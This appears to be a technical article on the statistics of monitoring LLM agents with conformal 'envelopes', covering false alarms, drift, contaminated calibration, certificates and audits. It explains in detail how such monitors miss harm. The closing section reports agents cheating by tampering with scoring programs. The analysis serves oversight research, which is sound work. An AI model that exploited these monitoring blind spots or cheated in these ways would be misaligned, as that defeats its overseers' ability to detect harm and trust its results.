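Suppose a company's agents complete a million runs a day, of which 10 are harmful. An envelope with 90% detection power and a 1% false-alarm rate catches 9 of the 10. It also flags about 10,000 normal runs, so only about one alarm in 1,100 comes from a harmful run.

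A better detection power barely helps, since catching all ten would make 10 of 10,010 alarms real. The false-alarm rate has to fall:

| False-alarm rate | False alarms a day | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 50,000 | 0.02% |
| 1% | 10,000 | 0.09% |
| 0.1% | 1,000 | 0.9% |
| 0.01% | 100 | 8% |
| 0.0009% | 9 | 50% |

For half the alarms to be real, the envelope can flag only nine normal runs a day, or about one in 111,000. *TraceAegis* reported a rate of 3.3% with DeepSeek-V3 on the clinic agent, which is more than 3,000 times higher. In that test, 97% of the alarms were real because half of the runs were abnormal. With the company's traffic, the same error rates would produce about 33,000 false alarms a day and fewer than ten real ones.

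The required false-alarm rate depends on how common harmful runs are. If they made up 2% of traffic, a rate of 1.8% would be enough. But even at 2%, most alarms from the detectors that Abbasi and colleagues tested would be false. One classifier ranked attacked runs above normal ones 88% of the time, yet only 7.6% of its alarms would be real. That share ranged from 3.9% to 11.7%, depending on how many of the normal runs resembled attacks.

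AlignmentCheck, a published prompt, has a language model judge whether each of an agent's actions serves the user's request. It isn't an envelope and needs no training on either benchmark, but it did better. On AgentDojo, it ranked hijacked runs as more suspicious than normal ones 93% of the time. If 2% of runs were hijacked, about 10% of its alarms would be real using Llama 3.3, and 32% using Claude Sonnet 5.5.

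A language model could also review the alarms from an envelope, as in Google's system. In the company's case, the model would have to dismiss 99.9% of the 10,000 false alarms while keeping the nine real ones. That may be hard, because those 10,000 runs are the most unusual of the day's normal runs.

Raising the threshold also lowers detection power, which the table doesn't show because it holds power at 90%. Suppose the scores of normal and harmful runs follow bell curves with the same spread, and the envelope has 90% power at a 1% false-alarm rate. If the threshold is raised until the false-alarm rate is 0.0009%, power falls to 25%, and the envelope would catch two or three harmful runs a day while raising nine false alarms. For half the alarms to be real, the threshold must rise until power is about 14%, when the envelope would catch one or two harmful runs a day and miss eight or nine.

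The studies above could not have confirmed such a low rate either. Even if none of Advani's 1,000 good test runs had triggered an alarm, this would have shown with 95% confidence only that the rate was below 0.3%. Setting a conformal threshold for a rate of 0.0009% requires at least 111,000 calibration runs, or about 333,000 for 95% confidence that the particular threshold achieves that rate.

The company logs 333,000 runs in eight hours, but nobody can read them all. At ten harmful runs per million, about three of them would be harmful. With 333,000 runs, the threshold is the highest calibration score, and a harmful run could easily set it. Later runs with the same fault would then trigger an alarm only if they scored higher.

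## What happens when behavior changes or differs between tasks?

A conformal threshold keeps its false-alarm rate only while new normal runs are exchangeable with the calibration runs. For the refund agent, this could stop being true in several ways:

- The model's developer releases an update, and the agent starts checking the refund policy twice.
- The shop adds a tool for store credit, so runs contain calls that no calibration run has.
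- The mix of customers changes, for example because the shop starts selling furniture.
- The agent keeps notes from one run to the next, so later runs depend on earlier ones and their order matters.
- The steps within a run depend on each other, which matters if the shop scores steps instead of whole runs.

### How much coverage a change can cost

Suppose the calibration runs are independent draws from a distribution P, and new normal runs come from a different distribution P′. Coverage can then fall by at most the total variation distance between P and P′, because this distance bounds the change in the probability of any set of runs, including the envelope.

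If furniture refunds grow from nothing to 5% of normal runs and the other runs stay the same, the distance is at most 5%. A 1% false-alarm rate can therefore rise to at most 6%. If the envelope flags every furniture refund, the rate becomes 0.95 × 1% + 5% = 5.95%, and the shop gets 119 false alarms a day instead of 20.

Barber, Candès and colleagues (2022) show in *Conformal Prediction Beyond Exchangeability* that only changes in the scores can affect the false-alarm rate. An update that rewords every email could push the distance between old and new runs close to 100%, making a bound based on that distance useless. But the shop's five features ignore wording, so if nothing else changes, the scores and the false-alarm rate stay the same. With an envelope over text embeddings, rewording could change both.

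*Post-Hoc Trajectory-Risk Certification for Modular LLM-Based Security Agents* (Li, 2026) gives an extreme example of a shift. Li calibrated language models to label network traffic with a set of candidate answers, then ran them on traffic from a different dataset. In all 12 tests, none of the sets contained the correct label, although two of the models ranked it first about 78% of the time. The models had been so confident on the original data that calibration produced a very strict threshold. In one test, a label needed a probability of 98.8% to enter the set, and no correct label got more than 86.6%.

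Nearly all the sets were empty, which an operator could notice without knowing any correct labels. With an envelope, the equivalent sign would be a very large number of alarms. A shift that makes normal runs more uniform would be harder to notice, because it leads to fewer alarms.

### Many steps in one run

Scoring each step as it happens lets an operator stop a run before the agent issues a refund. But with a 1% false-alarm rate per step, a run of 50 independent steps has a 1 − 0.99⁵⁰ = 39.5% chance of at least one false alarm. If the steps are dependent, that chance can be anywhere from 1%, when the same runs trigger an alarm at every step, to 50%, when no run triggers more than one alarm.

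The Bonferroni correction would allow each step a false-alarm rate of only 0.02%, which requires at least 4,999 calibration runs. Calibrating on the highest score in each run requires only 99. If any step exceeds the threshold, the highest score does too, so a conformal threshold on the highest scores limits the chance of any false alarm during the run.

*PASC* (Kotte, 2026) proves this for systems with several stages and tests it on a system that finds names in news text, links them to a database and classifies them. The target was 90% coverage for all three stages at once. Coverage was 86.5% with separate thresholds, 93.4% with the Bonferroni correction and 96.4% with a threshold on the highest score. With 1,000 calibration examples and no tied scores, the last method should in theory give at most 90.1%, so many scores were probably tied. In a simulated extension to six stages, coverage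 with separate thresholds fell to about 53% (0.9⁶).

Using the highest score works well only if scores are comparable across steps. If emails always score higher than look-ups, emails determine the threshold, and a very strange look-up may go unnoticed. The shop could avoid this by first converting each score to a rank among steps of the same kind in the training runs.

*Unpacking Failure Modes of Generative Policies* (2024) had already applied a similar approach to robots. In it, a robot plans 16 actions, carries out the first four and then plans again. The two plans overlap by 12 actions, and a monitor called STAC (statistical measures of temporal action consistency) measures how much they disagree and adds up the disagreements over the run. Because a disagreement can't be negative, the total never falls, so a run's final score is always its highest. A threshold set on the final scores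 of successful runs therefore limits the chance of a false alarm at any point in a new run.

In *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies*, Agia (2026) sets the threshold at the 95th percentile of scores from 50 successful runs for each simulated task and 10 for the real-world task. Fifty runs are enough to guarantee a false-alarm rate of at most 5% on average, but with ten runs, even a threshold at the highest score guarantees only a rate of at most 1/11, or 9.1%.

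In one simulated task, the robot had to cover an object but often released the cover too early. STAC caught only 12% of the failures, because the robot's plans were consistent even when they were wrong, and it raised false alarms on 7% of successful runs. Adding a vision-language model that watched the robot on video raised detection to 88% of failures and false alarms to 11% of successful runs, but the guarantee doesn't extend to this combination.

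### Errors that nobody can see online

Calibrating on the highest score requires scores for every step from the same runs. Li studies agents whose stages already have separate thresholds and can't be recalibrated together. The test agent classifies network traffic and then identifies the attack variant. Its trajectory-level miscoverage is the probability that at least one stage's set of candidate answers omits the correct one.

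With a 5% limit on the failure rate of each of two stages, the probability that at least one fails is at most 10%. It averaged 7.3% over 12 combinations of model and dataset, partly because the two stages sometimes failed on the same inputs. The exact rate for two stages is the sum of their individual rates minus the rate at which both fail. With three or more stages, knowing the individual rates and how often each pair fails together isn't enough to calculate the overall rate. Li constructs two cases with identical rates for every stage and every pair, but 73% of runs contain a failure in one case and 96% in the other.

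An operator can't observe trajectory-level miscoverage online, because that would require knowing the correct answer at every stage of each live run. The operator can count empty or ambiguous sets, but their frequency isn't the miscoverage rate. Similarly, the refund shop can count alarms but can't tell how many are false until somebody reviews them.

An audit of runs with known answers can estimate the rate, but a small audit may be useless. With 397 audited runs on one dataset and 109 on the other, Li's upper bound averaged 12.4%, which is worse than the 10% limit that requires no audit. With 3,500 and 1,376 audited runs, the average fell to 8.6%.

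### Rare tasks inside one envelope

Coverage is an average over all normal runs, so it can hide a task that the envelope handles badly. Suppose bulk returns make up 3% of the shop's normal runs. An envelope that flags 80% of them and 2.7% of other normal runs has 95% coverage overall, but it raises an alarm on 48 of the 60 normal bulk returns each day.

In Kotte's results, with the threshold on the highest score, coverage was 100% for the easiest four-fifths of the test examples and 82% for the hardest fifth.

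Ideally, the envelope would have the right coverage in each context, such as each exact customer request. Tibshirani and colleagues give a short proof that no useful method can guarantee this for every distribution. A request can be so specific that it almost certainly isn't in the log. The log then looks the same whether normal runs for this request are all alike or spread evenly over everything the agent could do. In the second case, 99% coverage requires an envelope that takes up 99% of the space of possible runs on average. Since the method uses only the log, its envelope must be that large in both cases.

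That is no better than accepting everything 99% of the time without looking at any data. If the space of possible runs has infinite size, the envelope's average size is infinite too. Stronger assumptions avoid this. For example, if an outcome depends linearly on the context with normally distributed noise, ordinary regression's prediction intervals have exact coverage in every context.

### Coverage by group

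The impossibility result doesn't apply to contexts that recur, such as types of task. The shop can group its calibration runs by context and set a separate conformal threshold for each group, which guarantees the false-alarm rate within every group.

This requires more calibration runs. Ten groups need at least 990 for a 1% rate on average, or 2,990 for 95% confidence in each group's threshold. Rare groups take the longest. The shop needs about five days to log 299 bulk returns, but 150 days to log 299 runs of a task that makes up 0.1% of traffic. For that task, it could instead accept a 5% rate, which takes only 19 calibration runs and gives one false alarm every ten days.

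The shop should group runs by the request, not by what the agent does. If it grouped them by their tool calls, a fault could move a run into a group with a looser threshold.

Sometimes the operator doesn't know which group a run belongs to. For example, a security team might monitor tool calls from five shops without seeing which shop each run comes from. Yang and Jin (2026), in *Multi-Distribution Robust Conformal Prediction*, note that calibrating on pooled data guarantees coverage only for the mixture of sources in the calibration sample. They instead compute a conformal p-value against each source and take the largest. The team would then raise an alarm only if a run is unusual for all five shops. This envelope is the union of the five shops' envelopes, and it has the promised coverage for every shop and for any mixture of them.

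The disadvantage is that a run that is normal for one shop raises no alarm at any other. To keep the union small, Yang and Jin learn a shared score. They prove that the smallest region with enough coverage for every source (here, each shop) is a level set of a weighted sum of the sources' densities, with weight only on the sources that are hardest to cover. These coverage guarantees don't extend to a sixth shop whose runs differ from those of the first five.

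### Thresholds that change over time

If behavior drifts gradually, recent runs are a better guide than old ones. Barber and colleagues give each calibration run i a weight wᵢ between 0 and 1. *Non-Exchangeable Conformal Risk Control* (2023) writes the resulting threshold compactly, as the smallest q for which

Σ wᵢ 1{sᵢ ≤ q} / (1 + Σ wᵢ) ≥ 1 − α

Here sᵢ is the score of run i, and 1{sᵢ ≤ q} equals 1 if that score is at most q and 0 otherwise. Coverage is then at least

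1 − α − Σ wᵢdᵢ / (1 + Σ wᵢ)

where dᵢ measures how much the distribution of the whole sequence changes when run i and the new run trade places. If the runs are independent, dᵢ is at most twice the total variation distance between the distributions of those two runs.

This holds for any joint distribution, so it also applies to an agent that keeps notes between runs. The operator must fix the weights before seeing the data, and Angelopoulos and colleagues add that no past run may have more weight than the new one. If the runs are exchangeable, every dᵢ is zero and the method loses no coverage.

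Suppose the distribution of normal runs moves by 0.001% in total variation with each run. With 10,000 equally weighted calibration runs, coverage could fall by as much as 10 percentage points under the bound. If each run instead weighs 0.1% less than the one after it, coverage could fall by at most 2 points. These are worst cases, but Barber and colleagues also found a difference on Australian electricity data, where the coverage of ordinary conformal intervals fell far below the 90% target for a long period, while the coverage of weighted intervals stayed close to it.

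The weights must add up to at least 99 for a 1% false-alarm rate. If they shrink by more than about 1% per run, they can't reach that total, and no finite threshold works.

Barber and colleagues also describe an earlier method for cases where only the mix of contexts changes. If furniture grows from 2% to 10% of requests, each furniture run in the calibration sample gets five times its old weight. The method assumes that the agent handles each kind of request as before and that the shop knows the new mix. It can't help with a product that the shop has never sold.

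Adaptive conformal inference, which Gibbs and Candès proposed in 2021, makes no assumption about how the data change. It adjusts the working error rate after every run:

αₜ₊₁ = αₜ + γ(α − eₜ)

Here eₜ is 1 after a false alarm and 0 otherwise, and γ is the step size. Each false alarm makes the next alarm less likely. With a target of α = 1% and γ = 0.005, the average false-alarm rate over 100,000 runs is within 0.2 percentage points of that target, however the data change.

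That guarantee covers only the long-run average. If αₜ starts at 1%, two false alarms in a row would lower it to 0.01%, which is below the smallest p-value that 1,000 calibration runs can produce. The envelope would raise no alarms for the next 18 runs. The method also depends on knowing which alarms were false, so someone must review each one promptly.

Sequential tests, which Barber and colleagues mention as related work, detect when runs have stopped being exchangeable, but they don't adjust the threshold. One kind works like a series of fair bets. The shop starts with an imaginary dollar and bets that each new run's score will rank among the most unusual 1% so far. A win multiplies the money by five, and a loss reduces it by about 4%. While the runs are exchangeable, the chance of ever reaching $100 is at most 1%.

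If 5% of runs suddenly start landing in the most unusual 1%, a dollar grows to $100 after about 110 runs, which the shop completes in less than an hour and a half. If the money had already been shrinking for months, it would take much longer to reach $100, so the shop would need to restart the bets regularly and accept an occasional false signal. The test needs no labels, but either a fault or a furniture launch could trigger it.

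### Slow deterioration

Many operators would recalibrate on recent runs, which is called a rolling baseline. If an agent is slowly getting worse, the baseline can shift with it, and the decline may go undetected.

Suppose the refund agent becomes 1% more generous every week. Refunds follow a lognormal distribution with an initial median of $50, and the shop flags the largest 1%. If the shop recalibrates its threshold every week, the false-alarm rate is about 1.03%, or one extra alarm every two days. Nobody would notice, but after a year the median refund is $84. If the shop had kept the original threshold, 3.5% of runs would trigger an alarm by then, or 70 a day instead of 20.

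An adaptive threshold has the same weakness if the system counts every alarm as false because nobody reviews them. The threshold then adjusts to keep the total alarm rate near 1%. If 5% of runs become faulty, it rises until at least four-fifths of the faulty runs pass without an alarm.

Keeping the original calibration sample as a second reference would reveal the drift in refunds. It would also keep triggering alarms about furniture long after furniture became normal, so someone has to decide which changes to accept.

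### Faulty runs in the calibration sample

Recalibrating often also leaves less time to vet the runs. Bashari, Sesia and Romano (2025), in *Robust Conformal Outlier Detection under Contaminated Reference Data*, show what happens if n₁ of the calibration runs are faulty and n₀ are normal:

false-alarm rate ≤ α − (n₁/(n₀ + 1)) × (1 − α − F₁)

F₁ is the average share of the faulty calibration runs that score at or below the threshold. Faulty runs usually score high, so F₁ is usually below 1 − α and the false-alarm rate falls below its target. If the faulty runs have unusually low scores, the rate can rise slightly above the target. With 20 faulty runs among 1,000 and a 1% target, it is at most 1.02%.

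The larger effect is on detection power. Take the earlier example of bell-curve scores, with 90% power at a 1% false-alarm rate. Adding faulty runs of the same kind to a large, clean calibration sample has this effect:

| Faulty share of the calibration sample | False-alarm rate | Detection power |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1% | 90% |
| 1% | 0.2% | 78% |
| 2% | 0.01% | 49% |
| 5% | 0.0004% | 20% |

An envelope that raises fewer false alarms than intended may therefore have a contaminated calibration sample. Bashari and colleagues found lower false-alarm rates than intended on nine real datasets. To avoid this contamination, the STAC robotics researchers manually removed successful runs with unacceptable behavior. If the sample includes a run where the robot closes a box but damages the lid, the monitor may not raise an alarm the next time a lid breaks.

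Deleting the highest-scoring runs without checking them can also remove normal runs, which raises the false-alarm rate. If the shop deletes its top 20 calibration runs and only five were faulty, it loses 15 unusual but normal runs, and the false-alarm rate rises to 2.4%.

Bashari and colleagues instead label a small number of the highest-scoring runs, for example 50, and delete only the confirmed faults. In their experiments, this recovered much of the lost power, especially when the target false-alarm rate was low and the sample contained few faults. This method would suit the company that can't read all of its 333,000 calibration runs, because checking the top 50 would almost certainly keep a harmful run from setting the threshold.

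## What can an envelope certify?

The refund shop can use its calibration runs to guarantee a bound on how often runs leave its envelope. It needs more evidence to bound harm, because harmful runs may stay inside the envelope and some of the runs that leave it may be harmless.

### The strongest certificate for the refund agent

The shop gets the lowest bound from its 1,000 calibration runs by setting the threshold at the highest calibration score, so that the region C contains all of them. It can then issue this certificate:

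*With 95% confidence, a new run falls outside C with probability at most 0.3%, provided that the shop fixed the score in advance and that the new run and the calibration runs are independent draws from the same distribution.*

The 95% refers to the luck of the calibration draw. The argument that gave 299 runs for a 1% false-alarm rate works for any rate ε. More than ε of runs can fall outside C only if none of the n calibration runs is among the most unusual ε of all runs, which has probability (1 − ε)ⁿ. The shop therefore needs

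(1 − ε)ⁿ ≤ 0.05, or n ≥ ln 0.05 / ln(1 − ε)

| Coverage | Calibration runs needed | Time to log them at 2,000 a day | Runs outside C per million, at the bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 299 | 4 hours | 10,000 |
| 99.9% | 2,995 | 1.5 days | 1,000 |
| 99.99% | 29,956 | 15 days | 100 |
| 99.9999% | 2,995,731 | 4 years | 1 |

Even 99.99% coverage allows 100 excursions in a million runs. If the shop wanted a 95% chance that none of the next million runs leaves C, it would need about 58 million calibration runs, or 80 years of logs.

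Thai and Nguyen prove that these numbers are the minimum for any deterministic bound that holds for every distribution, so reducing them requires further assumptions. Suppose a method certified 99% coverage with 95% confidence after only 200 runs, all inside a region fixed beforehand. If 1.2% of runs actually fall outside that region, 200 runs in a row would all fall inside it 9% of the time, which exceeds the 5% error rate that 95% confidence allows.

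As with any higher threshold, the lower bound costs some detection power.

### Auditing the assumptions

An auditor can check fairly easily that the shop fixed the score in advance. Before drawing the calibration runs, the shop records a cryptographic fingerprint of the scoring program and its settings. The auditor later recomputes the fingerprint and checks that it matches. The auditor can also look for gaps in the log's sequence numbers, which would suggest that someone deleted unfavorable runs.

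Independence is harder to establish. The auditor can check whether high scores cluster by customer, hour or tool outage. If the 1,000 runs were 200 groups of five near-identical runs, they would provide only as much evidence as 200 independent runs, and the bound would rise from 0.3% to 1.5%. Sampling at most one run per customer, and spreading the sampling over several weeks, reduces this risk.

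If the shop vets the calibration sample and removes faulty runs, the certificate's bound applies only to runs that would have passed the same vetting. A bound for all runs requires a random sample of all runs, including faulty ones.

The assumption that future runs resemble past ones is the weakest, because an auditor can find evidence against it but can't confirm it. The shop can record the versions of the model, prompt and tools, let the certificate lapse when any of them changes, and test incoming runs for signs of a shift. *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues, 2026) calls a similar condition the "transport assumption" and points out that its audit doesn't test it. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) treats having enough trials and having representative trials as separate requirements, so more trials can't make up for unrepresentative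 ones.

Frequent recalibration lowers the confidence that every certificate is right. If the shop issues a new 95% certificate every month from fresh data, the chance that at least one of the year's twelve is wrong can reach 46%. Certifying 99% coverage with 95% confidence in all twelve takes 546 runs a month instead of 299.

### From unusual runs to harmful runs

Let H be the event that a run causes harm, by some definition that the shop has written down. A harmful run is either outside C or inside it, so

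P(H) = P(H and X ∉ C) + P(H and X ∈ C) ≤ P(X ∉ C) + P(H and X ∈ C)

The probability of harm is therefore at most the probability of leaving the envelope C plus the probability of harm inside it. These probabilities refer to all runs, so a bound on P(X ∉ C) from vetted runs isn't enough. The shop can keep its threshold and count how many runs in a fresh, unfiltered random sample fall outside C.

Calibration gives no information about harm inside C. To measure that, somebody has to draw m runs at random from inside C and read them closely enough to recognize harm. If a share h of the runs inside C is harmful, the chance of finding none is (1 − h)ᵐ. Setting this equal to 0.05 gives h ≈ 3/m, because ln 0.05 is about −3. Kaur credits this "rule of three" to a 1983 paper by Hanley and Lippman-Hand. If the shop audits 300 runs and finds no harm, it has 95% confidence that at most 1% of the runs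 inside C are harmful.

Suppose none of 1,000 unfiltered runs falls outside C, and 1,000 audits inside C find no harm. To have 95% confidence in both bounds together, the shop can use 97.5% for each, which gives an upper bound on the harm rate of 0.37% + 0.37% = 0.74%. Up to 15 harmful runs a day would be consistent with this result.

The shop could have gotten a better bound without an envelope by auditing 1,000 runs drawn from all its traffic. If it had found no harm, it would have 95% confidence that at most 0.3% of runs are harmful. The sum also favors envelopes that are too broad, since a region that contains every possible run makes P(X ∉ C) zero.

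### What stopping or reviewing runs changes

An envelope helps when the shop acts on the runs outside it. If the shop stops every such run before it can do harm, only harm inside C remains, and 1,000 clean audits inside C bound the total harm rate at 0.3%.

Auditing 1,000 runs from all traffic could give this same number, but the shop is now more likely to get a clean audit. Suppose 0.5% of runs would be harmful and nine-tenths of those fall outside C. A random sample of 1,000 runs from all traffic would contain no harmful run only 0.7% of the time. Stopping the runs outside C reduces the harm, so 1,000 audits inside C would come back clean about 60% of the time. The evidence that harm is low still comes from the audits.

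If people review the runs outside C and miss a share b of the harmful ones, the sum becomes

P(H) ≤ b × P(X ∉ C) + P(H and X ∈ C)

With b = 20% and the earlier bounds of 0.37%, the total is 0.44% instead of 0.74%. The shop also needs evidence for b, for example from faulty runs it plants among the real ones. Once review is reliable, the shop can use a tighter envelope, because the extra runs outside C add work for reviewers but little harm.

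The intervention has to come before the harm. The refund agent pays the customer before it sends the email, so a score computed from the complete run comes too late to stop the payment. The shop would have to score each step or hold payments until the run ends. Stopping an agent halfway can also cause harm, for example if it has told a customer that a refund is coming but hasn't yet paid it. One of the four research questions in *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026), a survey of methods for specifying and enforcing safety properties, is whether blocking unsafe actions reliably leads to safe completion of the whole task.

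Logs can also support a direct guarantee about harm. *Controller-Agnostic Runtime Safety Certificates for Tool-Using AI Agents via Data-Driven Robust Reachability* (2026) describes an agent's situation with a few yes-or-no facts chosen by engineers, such as whether the refund agent has looked up the order. A filter built from logs aims to keep the probability of an unsafe outcome during a task below a chosen ceiling. The guarantee is meant to apply to any agent that obeys the filter, so it could still hold after a model update that would invalidate the shop's coverage certificate. But it depends on the chosen facts. If none of them records who receives the money, the filter can't detect a payment to a stranger.

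### What makes an audit count

An audit must use runs that nobody has already corrected. *Scan the Skill, Govern the Action* (2026) examines a rule that lets an agent act alone after ten clean approvals. At 95% confidence, ten clean runs can't rule out a failure rate as high as 25.9%. These runs also measure the agent and its reviewer together, because the reviewer rejected the bad actions. The operator needs to know how often the agent fails without a reviewer.

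Auditors make mistakes, and some harm leaves no trace in the log. If auditors recognize only 80% of harmful runs, the bound rises from 3/m to 3/(0.8m), so 300 clean audits support a limit of 1.25% instead of 1%.

Auditing mostly the strangest runs inside C is a sensible way to find faults, but it weakens the certificate. Suppose the shop uses 900 of its 1,000 audits on the most unusual 10% of runs inside C and 100 on the other 90%. If all the audits are clean, the harm rate among those ordinary-looking runs could still be almost 3%, and the bound for all runs inside C is 2.7%, instead of the 0.3% it would be if all 1,000 runs were chosen at random from C.

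An audit that finds harm needs a larger sample to support the same claim. *CORE-RL* (2026), which evaluates control policies learned by trial and error, gives the sample sizes for a 5% limit at 90% confidence: 45 test episodes with no failures, 77 with one, 105 with two and 132 with three. For the shop's 1% limit at 95% confidence, one harmful run raises the requirement from 299 audits to 473. The shop must choose the number of audits in advance. If it plans to stop at 299 if it finds no harmful runs and continue to 473 if it finds one, the chance of a false certificate rises from 5% to 7.6%.

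Low harm rates are the hardest to certify. Kaur calculates that a clean result on 520 test prompts is about 14 times as likely if the harm rate is 0.5% as if it is 1%, but only 1.3 times as likely if the rate is 0.05% as if it is 0.1%. Such a result is therefore almost no evidence about which of the two lower rates is true.

To certify that at most ten runs per million are harmful, the company with a million runs a day needs about 300,000 clean audits. At five minutes each, these would take one person more than 12 years of full-time work. If the true rate were ten per million, the company would get a clean result only 5% of the time. For a 95% chance of passing, the true rate would have to be about 0.17 per million, nearly 60 times lower than the rate the company wants to certify.

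A bound for one run also has to be converted before it applies to many attempts. Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues study dangerous tasks with several milestones that an agent must pass in order. In their example, auditors start an agent ten times at each of four milestones, and it fails every time. Under their assumptions, this gives 97.5% confidence that the agent's chance of completing the task is at most 1%. The result holds for up to 169 attempts at individual milestones if each failure sends the agent back to the beginning, but for only ten if the agent keeps its progress. Auditors may therefore need much more evidence for an agent that keeps notes between runs than for one that starts fresh each time.

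Multiplying success rates across milestones can also mislead. Suppose a hidden flaw is present in 1% of campaigns and makes every attempt succeed. Each milestone then has a 1% success rate in separate tests, but the chance of passing two in a row is 1%, not the 0.01% that multiplying gives.

### Certifying an envelope from simulated runs

The shop's certificate requires calibration runs that were not used to shape the region. The scenario approach, a method from control engineering, uses the same runs to choose a region and certify it.

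A box over the refund agent's five features has ten sides. The smallest box that contains all n runs usually depends on at most ten of them, the ones that touch its sides. Removing any other run leaves the box unchanged, so the other runs behave much like new ones that all happened to fall inside. For a region with d adjustable numbers, the probability that more than a share ε of new runs falls outside is at most

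Σ C(n, i) εⁱ (1 − ε)ⁿ⁻ⁱ, summed over i from 0 to d − 1

where C(n, i) is the number of ways to choose i runs out of n. Campi and Garatti (2007), in *The Exact Feasibility of Randomized Solutions of Robust Convex Programs*, proved that this bound is exact for one class of problems, so no general improvement is possible.

With d = 1, the sum is (1 − ε)ⁿ, the formula behind the shop's certificate. A box with ten sides needs 1,568 runs for 99% coverage at 95% confidence, instead of 299. If the shop fitted a box to all 5,000 of its logged runs, it could certify 99.7% coverage, about the same as with 1,000 separate calibration runs. The number of runs grows roughly in proportion to the number of sides, so a box over a 768-number embedding would need about 160,000 runs.

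The standard theory behind this approach requires a convex optimization problem, which excludes many flexible shapes, such as a region with two separate parts. It also does not guarantee that the box is close to the smallest possible region, and one unnoticed $5,000 refund would stretch the box to include it.

*Bridging conformal prediction and scenario optimization* (O'Sullivan, Romao and Margellos, 2025) shows that conformal calibration is a scenario problem with one adjustable number, the threshold, in which the operator discards the highest-scoring runs. If the operator discards r of n runs, the average probability that a new run falls outside the envelope is at most (r + d)/(n + 1), where d is the number of adjustable numbers. With 1,000 runs, nine discarded and d = 1, the bound is 10/1,001, the same rate that the ranking argument gives.

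Simulation can supply the large samples. *Online Bayesian Learning of Agent Behavior in Differential Games* (Bianchin, Lefringhausen and Hirche, 2026) predicts the movements of a system that two players control together, such as a person and a machine. The method estimates a player's goals from observed behavior, draws many plausible versions of those goals, and simulates the outcome under each. It then fits the smallest envelope that contains every simulated path, with an upper and a lower limit for each variable at each time step. Four variables over 51 time steps require 408 limits, and about 8,800 simulations give 95% confidence that at most 5% of further simulated paths leave the envelope.

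The guarantee covers only further simulated paths. If the model of the player is wrong, real behavior can leave the envelope far more often, and running more simulations won't reveal it. A simulation of the refund agent would also need invented customers, perhaps played by another language model. *Toward Pre-Deployment Assurance for Enterprise AI Agents* (2026) describes a commercial system that runs more than 20,000 simulations by combining customer personas with scenarios. Under the rule of three, 20,000 independent runs without a failure would bound the failure rate at 0.015%, but only if real customers and situations resemble the simulated ones and occur in the same proportions.

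### Verifying the agent itself

A statistical certificate cannot rule out every bad run. Verification instead tries to prove that an agent never breaks a rule, whatever its input. Two papers from November 2026 show that no method can do this for every agent that can run arbitrary programs.

*Pandora's Toolbox or Why Agent Safety Cannot Be Verified* (Franco and Gershenson, 2026) describes an agent that runs a harmless program p and then, if p finishes, runs a dangerous one. The agent is unsafe exactly when p finishes. A method that could always recognize unsafe agents could therefore determine whether any given program finishes, which is the halting problem and which no algorithm can solve. The paper also shows that agents that are each safe alone can be unsafe together. For example, one agent might only send a number, while another does something dangerous only when it receives that number.

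*No finite rulebook can certify every safe program* (Pérez-Acle, 2026) considers a gatekeeper that reads an agent's code before letting it run. If a rule bans some action, the gatekeeper can confirm every violation by running the program until it takes that action, but no checkable set of rules can confirm every safe program. One example is a program that searches for an even number above two that isn't the sum of two primes and performs the banned action if it finds one. Proving this program safe would mean proving Goldbach's conjecture. For rules that require a program to keep a secret or to eventually answer every request, neither compliance nor violation can always be confirmed.

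*AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (2026) cites Agarwal's related result that checking a nontrivial alignment property over all inputs is undecidable for systems that can compute anything a computer can. It adds that narrower systems and properties may still be easy to check.

These theorems have limited practical reach because they concern the worst possible program. Pérez-Acle generated 2.2 million random programs, and 1.6% of those the study could classify were unsafe. Running each program for eight steps missed up to 30% of the unsafe ones, depending on program length, but running it for 128 steps or more missed none. Pérez-Acle concludes that the obstacle is "adversarial, not typical". However, random programs are a poor model of software that an attacker wrote to pass a test.

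Time and memory limits make the question decidable, but answering it can still take too much computation. Franco and Gershenson prove that a verifier that only observes an agent's responses may have to try every possible context. If the context holds 100 entries with two possible values each, that is about 10³⁰ trials. Reading the agent's code doesn't make the problem easy in general, because it is PSPACE-complete, meaning it is as hard as any problem a computer can solve with memory polynomial in the size of the input.

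By comparison, 299 runs are enough to certify 99% coverage, because that certificate allows rare exceptions. Verification has to rule out every bad context, even one that might never occur in practice. Franco and Gershenson consider a looser definition of safety, closer to a statistical certificate, under which a randomly drawn input must have a probability below ε of leading to a dangerous request within a set number of steps. They regard it as useless against a malicious user, who chooses inputs instead of drawing them at random.

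The refund agent is easier to verify than the agents in these proofs because none of its four tools runs arbitrary code. Pérez-Acle shows that a gatekeeper needs only a checkable list that includes everything it must allow and nothing it must refuse, so it doesn't have to classify every program correctly. Linux uses this approach for small programs that extend the core of the operating system, and it rejects some safe ones as a result.

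For the shop, such a list could be a rule in the payment tool that blocks any refund above the order's price or above $500. If the agent has no other way to move money, the rule holds on every run, including runs that an attacker controls. The shop can combine this rule with its statistical certificate. If the shop stops runs outside C in time and 1,000 audits of runs inside C find no harm, it has 95% confidence that at most 0.3% of runs are harmful, or about six a day on average. The payment tool can also limit each run to one refund. Expected losses from harmful refunds are then at most $3,000 a day for as long as the assumptions hold.

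## Which harmful behavior can stay inside the envelope?

An envelope separates common runs from rare ones, and some harmful runs are common. Others only look common, because the features omit what makes them harmful or because the harm comes from many runs together. An agent may also cause harm in conditions that its logs don't cover.

### Misbehavior that is common

The AI safety firm Gray Swan publishes safety test results in its *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which measures how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks. Cheating includes tampering with the program that scores the work and crossing a boundary the agent should respect. In the December 2026 results, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs, averaged over 25 scenarios. Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash cheated in 62.8% (Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*).

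Like the refund agent's skipped photo checks, cheating can be too common for an envelope to leave out. If a share c of an agent's runs involves cheating and the envelope leaves out a share α of all its runs, the detection power against cheating is at most α/c:

| Model | Runs with cheating | Highest possible power, 95% coverage | Highest possible power, 99% coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% | 100% | 100% |
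| Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% | 62.5% | 12.5% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | 18.6% | 27% | 5.4% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% | 8% | 1.6% |

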